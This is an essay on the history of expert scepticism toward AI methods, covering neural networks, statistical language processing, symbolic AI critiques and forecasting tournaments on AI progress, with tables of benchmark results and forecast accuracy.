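Part of the difficulty lay in the units themselves. A threshold unit either fires or does not, so a tiny change in one of its weights usually changes nothing, and the network's error gives no hint of which way to adjust a weight several layers back. The solution was to replace the threshold with a smooth curve, such as

*y* = 1 / (1 + e^(−*z*))

where *z* is the unit's weighted total and *y* its output. A small change in any weight then produces a small change in the error, and calculus gives its size and direction.

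The procedure, called backpropagation, has four steps.

1. The network processes an example and produces an output.
2. For each output unit, the program computes an error signal, δ = (*y* − *t*)*y*(1 − *y*), where *t* is the correct answer.
3. It passes these signals backwards. The signal for a hidden unit with output *h* is *h*(1 − *h*) times the sum of the signals from the units it feeds, each multiplied by the weight of the connection.
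4. It changes each weight by a small amount proportional to −δ times the signal that the connection carried.

David Rumelhart, Geoffrey Hinton and Ronald Williams published the method in *Nature* in 1986 and showed that hidden units could learn useful features without anyone specifying them. Seppo Linnainmaa had already published the underlying calculation in 1970, and Paul Werbos had described a version in his 1974 doctoral thesis at Harvard, but neither had much effect on AI at the time. That delay is better evidence of lock-in than anything that happened in the 1960s. The field had abandoned neural networks because it lacked a training method, and when one appeared, hardly anyone was still looking. The field resembled Zollman's simulated community, in which nobody tests the method that everyone has dropped.

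The revival was quick. Chauvet quotes the cognitive scientist Paul Smolensky, who wrote in 1988 that the approach had grown within five years from "an obscure cult" into a movement whose meetings resembled pep rallies. Minsky and Papert reissued *Perceptrons* that year with a new prologue and epilogue. According to Liu, they felt that people had failed to learn its lesson and that history was repeating itself. Also in 1988, the philosopher Jerry Fodor and the psychologist Zenon Pylyshyn argued that networks were at best a way to implement a symbolic system. Their argument was about how to explain the mind, so networks' later success at practical tasks does not settle it.

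### The years around 2000

Neural networks fell out of favour again in the late 1990s. Yann LeCun, Yoshua Bengio and Hinton recalled in a 2015 review in *Nature* that most of their colleagues had thought it infeasible to learn many layers of features from raw data. People feared that training would get stuck at a local optimum, far from the best set of weights.

The doubters had good reasons to prefer support vector machines, a rival method whose training was guaranteed to find the best solution to the problem as posed. Support vector machines also performed about as well as neural networks. In a comparison that LeCun and his colleagues published in 1998, their best neural network misclassified 0.7% of the test images in MNIST, a benchmark of handwritten digits, and a support vector machine misclassified 0.8%. LeCun's networks were already reading cheques for American banks, which proved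 that they worked but not that they were better. With such similar results, an engineer could reasonably choose the method that was easier to train.

The fear that large networks would get stuck in poor local optima turned out to be mostly wrong. They usually reach solutions of similar quality wherever they start. In 2000, nobody had established whether the fear was justified. Researchers had a plausible worry, supported by experience with small networks, and treated it as a known fact about large ones. Testing it required training a large network on a great deal of data, and few people thought that was worth the expense.

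Hinton told several stories about this period in a lecture after he, LeCun and Bengio won the 2018 Turing Award, the highest honour in computer science. He said that one conference had rejected a paper on deep learning because it had already accepted another on the subject. A reviewer had told Bengio that neural networks had no place at a leading machine-learning conference. Another conference had rejected a paper by LeCun that beat the best existing results, because reviewers thought a system that learned everything by itself taught them nothing about vision.

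These are the winners' recollections, and leading conferences reject most of the papers they receive, so a rejection proves little. The reviewers' reasons are more informative. The first two had nothing to do with the quality of the work. The complaint about LeCun's paper shows the kind of disagreement over standards that Kuhn described, since the reviewers wanted to understand vision and LeCun wanted a system that could see. Better scores could not give the reviewers that understanding, but they eventually changed what most researchers in the field were trying to achieve.

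### The ImageNet result

The decisive test came in an annual competition based on ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs. Entrants trained their systems on about 1.2 million images in 1,000 categories. A system could name five categories for each test image, and its answer counted as an error if none was correct.

| Year | Winner's error rate | Type of winning system |
|---|---|---|
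| 2010 | 28.2% | Features designed by people |
| 2011 | 25.8% | Features designed by people |
| 2012 | 15.3% | Deep neural network |
| 2013 | 11.7% | Deep neural network |
| 2014 | 6.7% | Deep neural network |
| 2015 | 3.6% | Deep neural network |

Alex Krizhevsky, Ilya Sutskever and Hinton won in 2012 with a network of about 60 million weights, which they trained for five or six days on two graphics cards made for video games. Extra training images lowered their error rate slightly, but without them it was still only 16.4%, compared with 26.2% for the best entry from any other team.

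Most competitors had switched to deep networks by the following year. Like the geologists after 1967, they had little to lose by then and could repeat the result themselves. The result was also hard to explain away because the organisers had kept the test answers secret and applied the same rules to everyone.

The winning network used backpropagation and a layout that LeCun had developed in the late 1980s, along with several newer techniques. It differed from earlier networks mainly in having more labelled images and faster hardware. The researchers of 2000 were therefore right that networks did not clearly outperform the alternatives on the data and computers they had, but they were wrong to infer much from this about networks a thousand times larger.

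### Two verdicts on language machines

Statistical language processing has a similar history, and the engineer John Pierce of Bell Laboratories was central to its early part. Pierce had named the transistor and helped to develop communications satellites. In the 1960s he chaired the Automatic Language Processing Advisory Committee (ALPAC), which American government agencies had asked to assess machine translation.

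In 1954, researchers from Georgetown University and IBM demonstrated a computer translating a few dozen carefully chosen Russian sentences with a 250-word vocabulary and six grammar rules. They suggested that practical translation might be three to five years away. Twelve years and about $20 million later, ALPAC found no machine that could translate general scientific text well enough to use without human correction. Correcting the output could cost as much as translating from scratch, and the government had no shortage of translators. The committee saw "no immediate or predictable prospect of useful machine translation".

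This was a sound judgement of the systems of 1966. The philosopher Yehoshua Bar-Hillel, once an enthusiast, had explained in 1960 why the problem was so hard. To translate "the box was in the pen", a machine has to recognise that the pen is a child's playpen. This requires knowing that a toy box does not fit inside a writing instrument, and no dictionary or rule of grammar contains that fact.

ALPAC wanted the government to fund research on language as a science and pay for tools to help human translators, not to abandon the subject. But American funding for machine translation almost disappeared for years, and the report became known as proof that the idea had failed. The systems it examined relied on dictionaries and hand-written rules, so its findings had little bearing on a system that would learn from millions of translated sentences. Almost nobody could have built such a system in 1966,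 because so few texts existed in machine-readable form.

In 1969, Pierce published "Whither Speech Recognition?", a letter to an acoustics journal. He wrote that people in the field behaved like "mad inventors or untrustworthy engineers", who built one device after another and learned nothing from them. He argued that sponsors paid because the idea was glamorous, and that a demonstration on a few words from a few speakers did not show general progress. He also held that a machine could not recognise ordinary conversation unless it knew the language as well as a native speaker, because listeners use what they know to work out what they have heard. Bell Laboratories suspended its research on speech recognition until after he retired in 1971.

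### Speech recognition at IBM

Frederick Jelinek, a specialist in information theory, joined IBM in 1972 and led a group that treated speech recognition as a problem of probability. Given a sound recording *A*, their program looked for the word sequence *W* that maximised

*P*(*W*) × *P*(*A* | *W*)

The first term, called the language model, is the probability that anyone would say those words. The second is the probability that someone saying those words would produce that sound. By Bayes' rule, the word sequence with the highest product of the two is the most probable one given the recording.

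IBM's group estimated the language model largely by counting. To find how likely a word was to follow a given pair of words, a program counted how often the three appeared in sequence in a large body of text and divided by the count for the pair. "Two" and "too" sound the same, but "two" is far more common after "one or", so the program would choose it without any information about what a number is.

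Pierce was right that a recogniser needs expectations about what people say as well as the sound itself. But he wrongly assumed that only something close to human understanding could supply those expectations, when word counts could supply some useful ones. By the mid-1980s IBM had a dictation system with a vocabulary of 20,000 words, although users had to pause after each one.

His complaint about demonstrations was also sound, and the field improved after taking it seriously. From the mid-1980s, the Pentagon's research agency required the groups it funded to test their systems on the same recordings, and an outside body scored the results. This made small improvements visible, and sponsors no longer had to rely on an engineer's enthusiasm.

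Many linguists had a different objection, which came from Noam Chomsky. In 1957 he pointed out that neither "colorless green ideas sleep furiously" nor the same words in reverse order had ever occurred in English. He argued that a model based on counts would rule out both as equally remote from English, yet any speaker knows that only the first is grammatical. He was right about raw counts, which give both a probability of zero. Statisticians avoid zeros by estimating the probability of unseen word combinations from data on similar words, and in 2000 Fernando Pereira showed that a simple model of this kind rated the first sentence about 200,000 times as probable as the second. Chomsky's broader point still held, because a model that uses only the previous two words cannot ensure that a verb agrees with a subject ten words earlier.

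### The 1988 review

In the late 1980s the IBM group applied the same idea to translation. To translate a French sentence *f*, its program looked for the English sentence *e* that maximised *P*(*e*) × *P*(*f* | *e*). The group estimated the second term from the proceedings of the Canadian parliament, which exist in both languages.

The program worked out which words corresponded without being told. Suppose it has just two pairs, "the house" with "la maison" and "the flower" with "la fleur". It starts by giving "the" an equal probability of producing each of the three French words, so "la" has a probability of one-third. It then counts the possible matches within each pair. Because "la" appears alongside "the" twice, and "maison" and "fleur" only once each, the probability of "la" rises to a half. Repeating the count with the new probabilities raises it to 60%, and after many more rounds it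 approaches 100%.

The group submitted a paper on the method to a computational linguistics conference in 1988. The reviewer, whose comments the group later made public, wrote that Warren Weaver had proposed a statistical approach in 1949 and that everyone had recognised it as mistaken by 1950. The reviewer added that "the crude force of computers is not science" and called the paper beyond the conference's scope.

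The review cites an old failure but does not address whether its causes still applied. In 1950 researchers lacked a large collection of translated text and a computer that could process it, but the IBM group had both by 1988. The chess specialists made a similar error when they rejected a good plan because the feature that had once ruined it was still on the board.

The organisers accepted the paper in spite of the review, so the field did not suppress the method. It would also have been reasonable to doubt how good the translations would be. In a test the group published in 1990, the program translated 48% of 73 French sentences acceptably, using a vocabulary of only 1,000 words. In American government tests a few years later, judges found IBM's system more fluent than Systran, an established rule-based system, but less faithful to the meaning. A careful sceptic could have pointed to those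 results until well into the 1990s. By 2007 Google had finished replacing Systran with its own statistical system, which it began replacing with neural networks in 2016.

### What the victors neglected

Kenneth Church helped lead the statistical revival at Bell Laboratories, and later thought it had succeeded too completely. In "A Pendulum Swung Too Far" (2011) he described a field that switches approach about every twenty years, from statistics in the 1950s to rules and theory in the 1970s and back to statistics in the 1990s. He and his colleagues had revived statistics for practical reasons. Large amounts of text had become available, and they thought it better to solve a simple problem than to fail at a hard one. By 2011 their students were learning statistical methods as if no one had ever seriously argued against them.

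Church wanted students to read Pierce, Chomsky and Minsky because their objections still applied. Language models that used only the previous few words still missed grammatical links between distant words. Many popular programs for sorting documents added up weighted evidence from individual words, so they had the same limits as a single-layer perceptron. Church thought the field had been working on the easy problems, and that its students would be poorly prepared when those ran out.

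His examples are good evidence that a community can forget sound objections once it has won the argument, but two changes of direction are too few to establish a regular cycle. (Chauvet finds a thirty-year cycle in much the same history.) Church also suspected that the field would next swing back towards theory. Instead, the ImageNet result came a year later, and neural networks soon took over language processing as well. They overcame both of the limits he had described, since they can do more than add up separate pieces of evidence and can relate words that are far apart. But they did so by learning even more from data, with less linguistic theory than before. Chomsky and Minsky were right about what the simpler models could not do, but their objections were a poor guide to which method would eventually do it.

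## Cases in which doubts about new AI methods were justified

Neural networks and statistical translation eventually worked, so the experts who dismissed them now look stubborn. Other AI methods met equally firm doubts and never did what their supporters had promised. Doubters can be right by luck, so it matters whether their reasons explain what went wrong.

### The promises of Simon and Minsky

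In 1957 Herbert Simon, a founder of symbolic AI, predicted that within ten years a computer would be world chess champion, prove an important new theorem and write music that critics admired. IBM's Deep Blue beat the world chess champion, Garry Kasparov, in 1997, forty years after the prediction.

Simon's best-known forecast, that machines would be capable "within twenty years, of doing any work that a man can do", was wrong. Writers often date it to 1965, when he reprinted it in a book, but Muehlhauser (2016), who traced famous AI forecasts to their sources for the grant-maker Open Philanthropy, dates it to 1960. Simon was not forecasting the end of human work. In the next lines, he wrote that he expected people to keep their greatest economic advantage in rough physical surroundings and in face-to-face services.

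Marvin Minsky wrote in 1967 that within a generation the problem of creating artificial intelligence would be "substantially solved". That forecast also failed, even counting a generation as thirty years. In 1970, *Life* magazine attributed to him the more extreme forecast that a machine would have average human intelligence in three to eight years. This is poor evidence of what he believed, because Minsky denied having said it and the article was careless, even getting Alan Turing's first name wrong by calling him "Ronald".

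Simon and Minsky were also more optimistic than many of their colleagues. In a 1972 survey of 67 British and American computer scientists in or near the field, 27% expected adult human-level intelligence within 20 years, 32% in 20 to 50 years and 42% in more than 50 years. As Muehlhauser points out, most early papers on AI gave no date, and researchers who expected slow progress had less reason to write about it.

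### Dreyfus's criticism of symbolic AI

In *Alchemy and Artificial Intelligence*, the philosopher Hubert Dreyfus (1965) compared AI researchers' promises with their results and described a pattern of early success, bold forecasts and unexpected difficulty. A chess program that Herbert Simon had helped write lost to a ten-year-old novice in 1960. A reviewer had praised another program for discovering a geometrical proof that the greatest mathematicians had missed for 2,000 years, but Dreyfus found that the proof was already attributed to Pappus, who lived around AD 300.

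Herbert Gelernter, who wrote the geometry program, said in 1960 that three years earlier most people had doubted it would exist by then. He added that hardly any expert would now deny that machines would be proving interesting theorems in number theory within three years, but by 1963 machines were not doing so. Gelernter had treated the doubters' mistake about one task as evidence about a much harder one. Anyone who cites the history of neural networks to support an unrelated new method makes the same error.

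Dreyfus argued that people rely on abilities that programmers had left out of their programs. A chess player senses which part of the board matters before working out any moves, and a listener understands an ambiguous sentence without considering every possible meaning. Symbolic programs had to search through explicit options. After reading the original, Muehlhauser judged that Dreyfus had been largely right, and for roughly the right reasons, though he had expected the arguments to be poor.

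Dreyfus's reasons explain why symbolic AI stalled, but he drew too broad a conclusion from them. He held that significant progress on the harder kinds of intelligent activity required an entirely different sort of computer, whose only prototype was the brain. Digital computers now handle a great deal of ambiguous language by running neural networks, which learn from examples what nobody managed to write down as rules. Muehlhauser notes that Dreyfus often wrote "digital computer" when he meant one programmed by symbolic methods. In an essay, Dreyfus and his brother Stuart, an engineer, distinguished researchers who used logic to solve problems from those who simulated neurons and studied learning. The 1965 evidence concerned the first group, so it could not settle what the second might achieve.

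Hubert Dreyfus's remarks about the performance of AI programs at the time quickly went out of date. He wrote in 1965 that no chess program could play even at amateur level, and in 1967 he lost a game to one written at MIT.

### The Lighthill report

Britain's Science Research Council asked the applied mathematician James Lighthill to assess AI as an outsider. He spent two months on his survey, which the council published with comments from specialists as the *Lighthill Report* (Lighthill, Sutherland and colleagues, 1973). Lighthill and the specialists disagreed mainly about general-purpose robots and problem-solvers. Lighthill approved of automating particular tasks and of using computers to study the brain, but he thought the general work meant to connect the two had failed. The psychologist Stuart Sutherland defended that work as the basic research on which both depended.

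Lighthill blamed the combinatorial explosion, the rapid growth in the number of possibilities as a problem gets larger. A typical chess position allows about 35 moves, so a program that examines every sequence of *n* moves, counting each player's moves separately, must consider about 35ⁿ sequences. That is 1.5 million for four moves and more than two trillion for eight. A computer a million times faster could search fewer than four moves further in the same time. According to Lighthill, programs avoided this problem only when programmers supplied a great deal of human knowledge about the particular task.

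Lighthill also considered the best evidence against his view, a program by Terry Winograd at MIT that could discuss and rearrange toy blocks on an imaginary table. He praised it highly but correctly predicted that its methods would not extend to a much wider range of subjects.

John McCarthy, who had given AI its name, replied in *Review of "Artificial Intelligence"* that researchers had known about the combinatorial explosion from the beginning and used heuristics, or rules of thumb, to contain it. But knowing about the problem did not mean they had solved it, and he admitted that some people had briefly been too optimistic about general-purpose heuristics. He also mentioned a £250 bet, which he later lost, on how well computers would play chess by 1978.

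Lighthill correctly accepted the view that nobody would build a general system able to learn from a large body of knowledge before 2000, and he sensibly refused to speculate about what might happen after that. He was less reliable about particular tasks. Recognising handwriting appeared "completely out of reach" to him, and he thought money spent on recognising ordinary speech had been "wholly wasted". IBM's dictation system and LeCun's cheque-reading networks later made progress on both by learning from data. Lighthill had considered learning in speech recognition, but thought it feasible only for a tiny vocabulary such as the ten digits.

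Lighthill's forecast may have been partly self-fulfilling. He predicted that general AI would lose prestige and then funding, and his report damaged British confidence in the field for almost a decade. The decline of British AI is therefore weak evidence that he was right. American laboratories were not subject to his report and built no general system either, which is stronger evidence.

### Expert systems and the Fifth Generation

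By the early 1980s many researchers had turned from general intelligence to expert systems, which did the kind of specialised work that Lighthill had recommended. One system, R1, configured computer orders for the Digital Equipment Corporation and was saving the company an estimated $40 million a year by 1986. The chemical company DuPont had 100 expert systems in use and 500 in development. The AI industry's sales grew from a few million dollars in 1980 to billions in 1988.

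Several prominent doubters were AI researchers. In 1984 Minsky and Roger Schank argued that expert systems used twenty-year-old programming techniques that cheaper computers had merely made practical. The same year, Drew McDermott opened a panel discussion by warning that excessive expectations could lead to an "AI winter", a collapse in funding and interest. Such a collapse began about five years later.

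Mitchell (2021), in *Why AI is Harder Than We Think*, attributes the brittleness of expert systems to a lack of common sense. The specialists who supplied the rules left out knowledge they did not realise they were using, and the programs failed in situations the rules did not cover. Dreyfus had made a similar argument two decades before expert systems collapsed, when none had yet been sold, so the collapse supports his argument more strongly than it would support an explanation devised afterwards.

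But some expert systems succeeded. Muehlhauser concludes that most of the excitement concerned useful specialised programs, not human-level intelligence, and R1 was such a program. Promoters were wrong to assume that this success would extend to much broader jobs, such as combining the knowledge of several specialists to diagnose patients better than any doctor. Someone who dismissed expert systems entirely in 1980 would have been right that they would not produce general intelligence, but would have overlooked the value of programs like R1, which saved $40 million a year.

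Japan's Fifth Generation project, announced in 1981, aimed to build intelligent computers within ten years using logic programming, in which a computer derives answers from stated facts and rules. By 1992 the project had spent more than 50 billion yen and produced working machines that carried out many logical steps at once, but few people found a use for them. Mitchell attributes the project's failure to brittleness and lack of generality. Those weaknesses explain why the machines were not intelligent, but the machines also found few buyers because ordinary computers were improving so quickly that specialised ones offered little advantage, whatever the merits of logic programming.

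### Radiologists and driverless cars

In 2016 Geoffrey Hinton said that people should stop training radiologists and that it was "completely obvious" that deep learning would outperform them within five years. AI Forecast Ledger's *Every AI forecast, graded against reality* (2026) classes the forecast as a miss. The number of American radiologists rose from 30,723 in 2014 to 36,024 in 2023, and workforce researchers expect the shortage of radiologists to persist.

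The number of radiologists is relevant to Hinton's advice about training, but it does not show whether a program can read a scan better than a radiologist. Radiologists now use deep learning, and by 2025 American regulators had authorised more than 900 AI products for radiology. Most of these products perform a narrow task, such as flagging a possible stroke, while radiologists also choose examinations, carry out procedures and discuss results with other doctors. Hinton told The New York Times in 2025 that he had spoken too broadly, had meant only image analysis, and had been wrong about the timing but not the direction.

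The doubters who said that reading images is only part of a radiologist's job were therefore right. There is much less support for the view that neural networks would never read scans well. The headcounts stop in 2023, so they can't show how newer systems will affect employment.

Forecasts about driverless cars also missed their dates, although the method itself did not fail. In a 2015 headline, the *Guardian* predicted that from 2020 readers would be permanent passengers in their own cars. In 2019 Elon Musk said that Tesla would have more than a million cars with full self-driving within about a year. Mitchell wrote in mid-2021 that no such prediction had come true.

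The main difficulty was the endless variety of unusual situations on the road. McCarthy had explained this in his reply to Lighthill, who had praised automatic landing systems for aircraft. Those systems relied on radio signals and a clear, straight runway. Landing on a dirt strip with potholes and cows would be much harder, and driving in an uncontrolled environment would be harder still.

Waymo, owned by Google's parent, Alphabet, opened a driverless ride service to the public in Phoenix in 2020. By spring 2025 it provided more than 250,000 paid rides a week in several American cities with about 1,500 cars. In 2026 such services have spread further but still operate only in selected areas, and nobody sells a car that can drive itself everywhere a person can. The doubters' concern about unusual situations explains both why the technology was late and how it eventually succeeded, because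 restricting where the cars go reduces the number of such situations they meet.

Someone who said in 2016 that driverless cars would not be common by 2020 was right. In 2020, someone who had said they would never carry the public looked equally right, but that prediction later proved wrong. Asking both sceptics what they expected to see in the meantime could have distinguished their views earlier. If a method only needs more time, it should handle more of the promised task each year, perhaps starting in easy conditions, as Waymo's cars did. If the method is inadequate, extra effort should produce little progress outside its original demonstrations, as happened with Winograd's program.

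### Why forecasters repeat the same mistakes

Mitchell traced overconfidence about AI to four fallacies:

1. People treat success at a narrow task as a first step towards general intelligence. Stuart Dreyfus compared this to a monkey that climbs a tree and claims to be getting closer to the moon.
2. They assume that whatever people find easy must be easy for machines, although walking through a crowd has proved harder to automate than chess.
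3. They use human words for what programs do. McDermott complained in 1976 that a programmer who names a routine "UNDERSTAND" may fool himself, and suggested calling it "G0034" to see whether anyone would still believe that it understood.
4. They assume that intelligence belongs to the brain alone and owes little to the body.

Some of these warnings have held up better than others since 2021. The second has held up fairly well, since language models now do advanced mathematics while robots still struggle with ordinary housework. The first looks weaker when applied to Mitchell's own example, a description of GPT-3 as a step towards general intelligence. According to AI Forecast Ledger, Google DeepMind's Gemini Deep Think reached the gold-medal standard at the 2025 International Mathematical Olympiad, solving five of six problems perfectly. Such models developed from the same general approach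 as GPT-3, which has led much further than the comparison with a monkey climbing a tree suggested, though it may still stop short of human-level ability. The progress of systems without bodies is also evidence against the fourth warning, but doesn't refute it.

Mitchell's list is therefore more useful for checking an argument than for judging its conclusion. Someone who infers human-level intelligence from one impressive demonstration has reasoned badly, but the method may still succeed.

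*How We're Predicting AI—or Failing To* (Armstrong and Sotala, 2012) looked for patterns in 95 dated forecasts of human-level AI. Of the 62 expert forecasts, 21 (34%) gave a date 16 to 25 years away, as did 13 of the 33 non-expert forecasts (39%). The 15 forecasts whose dates had already passed showed much the same pattern. The paper concluded that experts predicted no better than non-experts.

Armstrong and Sotala misread a spreadsheet when they compared experts with non-experts. Grace (2016), in *Error in Armstrong and Sotala 2012*, found that the column they had used recorded how someone reached a forecast, not whether that person was an expert. Ray Kurzweil and several others appeared in both groups. Armstrong and Sotala acknowledged the error, and Armstrong supplied new figures.

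| Group | Forecasts 10 to 25 years ahead | Forecasts more than 75 years ahead |
|---|---|---|
| Researchers aiming at general AI | 54% | 8% |
| Other AI researchers | 27% | 23% |
| Futurists | 47% | 20% |
| Others | 13% | 50% |

The data are sparse, but people working directly on general AI gave short forecasts twice as often as other AI researchers, perhaps because optimists choose that work. Even the corrected figures come from a narrow set of people. Muehlhauser found that 46 of 65 forecasts in a version of the collection came from three sources: the earliest AI scientists, a close circle of futurists, and one blogger's interviews.

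A collection of forecasts compiled in 2012 also could not show that any forecast of human-level AI had succeeded, because no such system existed. Until one exists, every forecast whose date passes counts as a failure, however skilful the forecaster, while a prediction that it will never exist cannot fail. Forecasts made after 2000 that looked 15 to 25 years ahead gave dates between about 2015 and 2037, so many are still undecided.

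### What collections of cases leave out

Since most new methods fail, a sceptic with no skill can be right most of the time while missing the methods that succeed. Suppose that 5 of 100 new methods will succeed. One reviewer rejects all of them, and another recognises 80% of the successes and 90% of the failures. The table gives average results, so some counts are not whole numbers.

| | Rejects everything | Judges each method |
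|---|---|---|
| Successes endorsed | 0 | 4 |
| Successes missed | 5 | 1 |
| Failures endorsed | 0 | 9.5 |
| Failures rejected | 95 | 85.5 |
| Correct verdicts | 95 | 89.5 |

The reviewer who rejects everything is right more often but misses every method that succeeds. The second reviewer endorses 13.5 methods, of which only 4 succeed, but her opinion is far more useful because her endorsement raises a method's chance of success from 5% to about 30%, and her rejection lowers it to about 1%. If missing a success is *c* times as bad as backing a failure, she also does less harm when *c* + 9.5 is less than 5*c*, or when *c* is above about 2.4. A funder who thinks a successful method is worth ten failed projects should therefore prefer her, despite her lower score.

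A historian could make either reviewer look foolish or wise by choosing cases according to how they ended. In a book about only the 5 successes, the first reviewer would look like a dogmatist who was wrong every time, while in a book about only the 95 failures, the same person would look like the only one who rightly doubted the hype. The second reviewer would look like a visionary if the book covered only her 4 good endorsements, and gullible if it covered only her 9.5 bad ones.

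Lists of vindicated outsiders include Hinton but leave out people who promoted equally unpopular methods that never worked. Lists of failed predictions are also selective, because they leave out promises with deadlines that people met. AI Forecast Ledger tracks the "loudest" forecasts and has settled only five, one of which came true. That 20% is weak evidence about AI forecasts in general, because people who make careful forecasts attract less attention.

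Claude Shannon, the founder of information theory, could be cited both as a failed enthusiast and as a justified sceptic about the machines of his day. Mitchell quotes a 1961 statement in which he confidently expected something close to a science-fiction robot within 10 or 15 years. Muehlhauser quotes another from the same year, in which he suggested that efficient machines for recognising patterns or translating languages might need a new kind of computer, in which no single component had a function that anyone could easily describe. In this second statement, he also anticipated something like neural networks.

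A fairer test would take every method researchers proposed in a given year, or every project one agency funded, and record what experts thought of each one before anyone knew the results. Nobody appears to have done this for the history of AI.

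## Forecasting records on AI progress

Forecasting tournaments avoid much of the selection bias in histories of AI, because the organisers choose the questions before anyone knows the answers. The psychologist Philip Tetlock began the best-known study of this kind in the 1980s and published the results in *Expert Political Judgment* (2005). Over about twenty years he collected some 82,000 forecasts from 284 people who commented or advised on politics and economics for a living. On average, their forecasts were about as accurate as giving every possible outcome the same probability, and less accurate than simple formulas that continued recent trends. They were no more accurate inside their own speciality than outside it.

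Tetlock borrowed Isaiah Berlin's distinction between hedgehogs, who explain most things with one big idea, and foxes, who draw on many smaller ones. The foxes forecast better. The hedgehogs did worst on long-range forecasts about their own subject, and people ask for roughly that kind of forecast when they question an AI expert committed to one approach. The result may not carry over to AI, though, because AI benchmark scores tend to rise every year, while political experts have few steady trends to follow.

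### The MATH and MMLU forecasts

In August 2021 Jacob Steinhardt, a computer scientist at the University of California, Berkeley, paid for forecasts of the best score any AI system would reach on four benchmarks over the next four years. The forecasters worked through Hypermind, a platform that pays people for accuracy. Steinhardt's group had created one of the benchmarks, MATH, a set of problems from school mathematics competitions. At least one person had told the group that MATH was pointless because it was too far beyond what models could do. Another benchmark, MMLU, consists of multiple-choice exam questions from secondary-school to postgraduate level.

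The best MATH score at the time was 6.9%. The forecasters expected 12.7% by 30 June 2022, and the result was 50.3%. On MMLU they expected 57.1%, and the result was about 68%. They had given both outcomes very low probabilities. Their forecasts for the two vision benchmarks were much closer, slightly too low for recognising actions in video and slightly too high for coping with images altered to fool a classifier. Steinhardt would probably have done worse on MATH, since he was surprised that they expected a score above 50% by 2025.

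Part of the miss was due to unlucky timing and part to limits on how wide a range forecasters could enter on Hypermind's website. The record MATH score came out on 30 June, the day of the deadline, so the forecasters would have looked much better if the deadline had been a day earlier. Eli Lifland, who took part, thought there was a 40% chance that his range for MMLU would have covered the result without the website's limit. For MATH, he was 90% sure that the score would still have exceeded his 95th percentile. Steinhardt had separately paid a well-regarded group about $2,500 to forecast the 2026 MATH score with no such limit, and they had given AI only about a 25% chance of passing 50.3% by then.

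Within weeks of this surprise, Steinhardt published his own forecasts for June 2023. The result on MATH was 69.6%, slightly below his median forecast, and the result on MMLU was somewhat above his median. Forecasters on Metaculus, a public forecasting website, did at least as well. Those on Hypermind did reasonably well on MATH but badly underestimated MMLU again, with a median of 72.5% when combining two published methods should already have given about 74%. That looks more like inattention than dogmatism. The people who followed the field closely had corrected most of their error within a year.

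The 2023 result also depended on the rules, which excluded calculators. Soon after the deadline, a version of GPT-4 that could run code scored 84.3% on MATH. A forecast can be right or off by fifteen points depending on whether the model may use a tool that working mathematicians have.

### The Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament

In 2022 the Forecasting Research Institute, where Tetlock is chief scientist, ran a larger competition about threats to humanity from AI, climate change, nuclear war and pandemics. Its 169 participants were 80 superforecasters (generalists with exceptional records in earlier tournaments) and 89 experts, according to the institute's *Results from the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament*. The competition ran in four stages from June to October, and the organisers rewarded accurate forecasts and arguments that improved other participants' forecasts.

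By mid-2025, 38 of the 172 questions had answers. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* gives the probabilities each group had assigned to the outcomes that occurred on four AI questions.

| What happened | Domain experts' probability | Superforecasters' probability |
|---|---|---|
| The best score on MATH | 21.4% | 9.3% |
| The best score on MMLU | 25% | 7.2% |
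| The best score on QuALITY, a test of reading long texts | 43.5% | 20.1% |
| Gold-medal performance at the International Mathematical Olympiad in July 2025 | 8.6% | 2.3% |
| Average | 24.6% | 9.7% |

Both the experts and the superforecasters expected less progress than occurred, the superforecasters especially. The experts gave the Olympiad result a probability of 8.6%, nearly four times the superforecasters' 2.3%, but their Brier scores were similar (0.84 and 0.95, where lower is better).

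The Olympiad result owed something to luck. Epoch AI's *We didn't learn much from the IMO* (2025) points out that five of the six problems in 2025 were of easy or medium difficulty, which had happened only once before since 2000. The sixth was so hard that no language model found the right answer. Solving five was just enough for gold, so the same systems might have missed it in a typical year with two hard problems. Epoch AI also thinks the medal revealed little new ability, because a Google model had already solved a harder problem from an American competition by May. This is a good reason not to treat the medal as a leap forward in the summer of 2025, but it doesn't excuse the forecasts, because the May result would also have surprised most people in 2022.

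Both groups made the opposite mistake on climate technology, overestimating progress. The median expert expected hydrogen made with renewable electricity to cost $3.50 a kilogram in 2024 and the median superforecaster expected $4.50, but it cost $7.50. Machines that remove carbon dioxide from the air captured 0.01 million tonnes that year. The superforecasters had expected 0.32 million and the experts 0.60 million, sixty times the actual amount.

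Experts in AI and in climate technology both expected faster progress in their fields than the superforecasters did. The AI experts were more accurate than the superforecasters, and the climate technology experts were less accurate. The AI experts may have done better because they understood AI better, or because specialists generally expect rapid progress in their own subject and AI happened to progress rapidly. The AI questions alone are not enough to tell which explanation is right.

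Across all 38 questions, the superforecasters and the experts were about equally accurate. The best and worst groups of participants differed by only 0.18 standard deviations, which could easily be due to chance. The superforecasters and experts both did far better than a sample of educated members of the public, who scored about as well as a participant at the 3rd percentile.

However, individual forecasters did not beat either of two simple rules: assuming that nothing will change, and trend extrapolation, which continues the recent rate of change. Taking the median of everyone's forecasts improved accuracy by about one standard deviation, which was perhaps enough to beat the no-change rule but not trend extrapolation.

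The no-change rule did well partly because many questions concerned unlikely events that did not happen. It would have failed badly on the AI benchmarks, where scores rose a great deal, as would a reviewer who rejects every new method. Trend extrapolation is harder to dismiss on these grounds, because it allows for progress and does not require judging whether a method is any good.

In the tournament, the correlations between accuracy on these questions and beliefs about risks by 2100 were all close to zero. The results therefore don't show that optimists or pessimists about AI are better forecasters, or whose long-term views to trust.

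### A panel that answers repeatedly

The institute has since set up the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP), which regularly collects forecasts from AI scientists, people in industry, policy researchers, economists and superforecasters. In a survey at the end of 2025, the median expert expected the best score on LiveCodeBench Pro (Hard), a benchmark of difficult programming problems, to be 14% in 2026 and 33% by the end of 2030. OpenAI's GPT-5.2 reached 33% soon after the survey closed, according to the Forecasting Research Institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research*.

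Progress expected to take five years seemed to arrive almost at once, but the benchmark is small. A reader replied that 33% meant 5 problems out of 15. The four leading models had previously solved one problem each, and three different problems between them. A model with a long-run success rate of 14% would solve at least five of 15 about 5% of the time. Luck is therefore unlikely to explain any one model's score, but more likely to explain the best score among many models. The problems also change over time, and a later, harder set cannot lower the result that counts. The experts were probably too pessimistic, though by less than five years' worth of progress.

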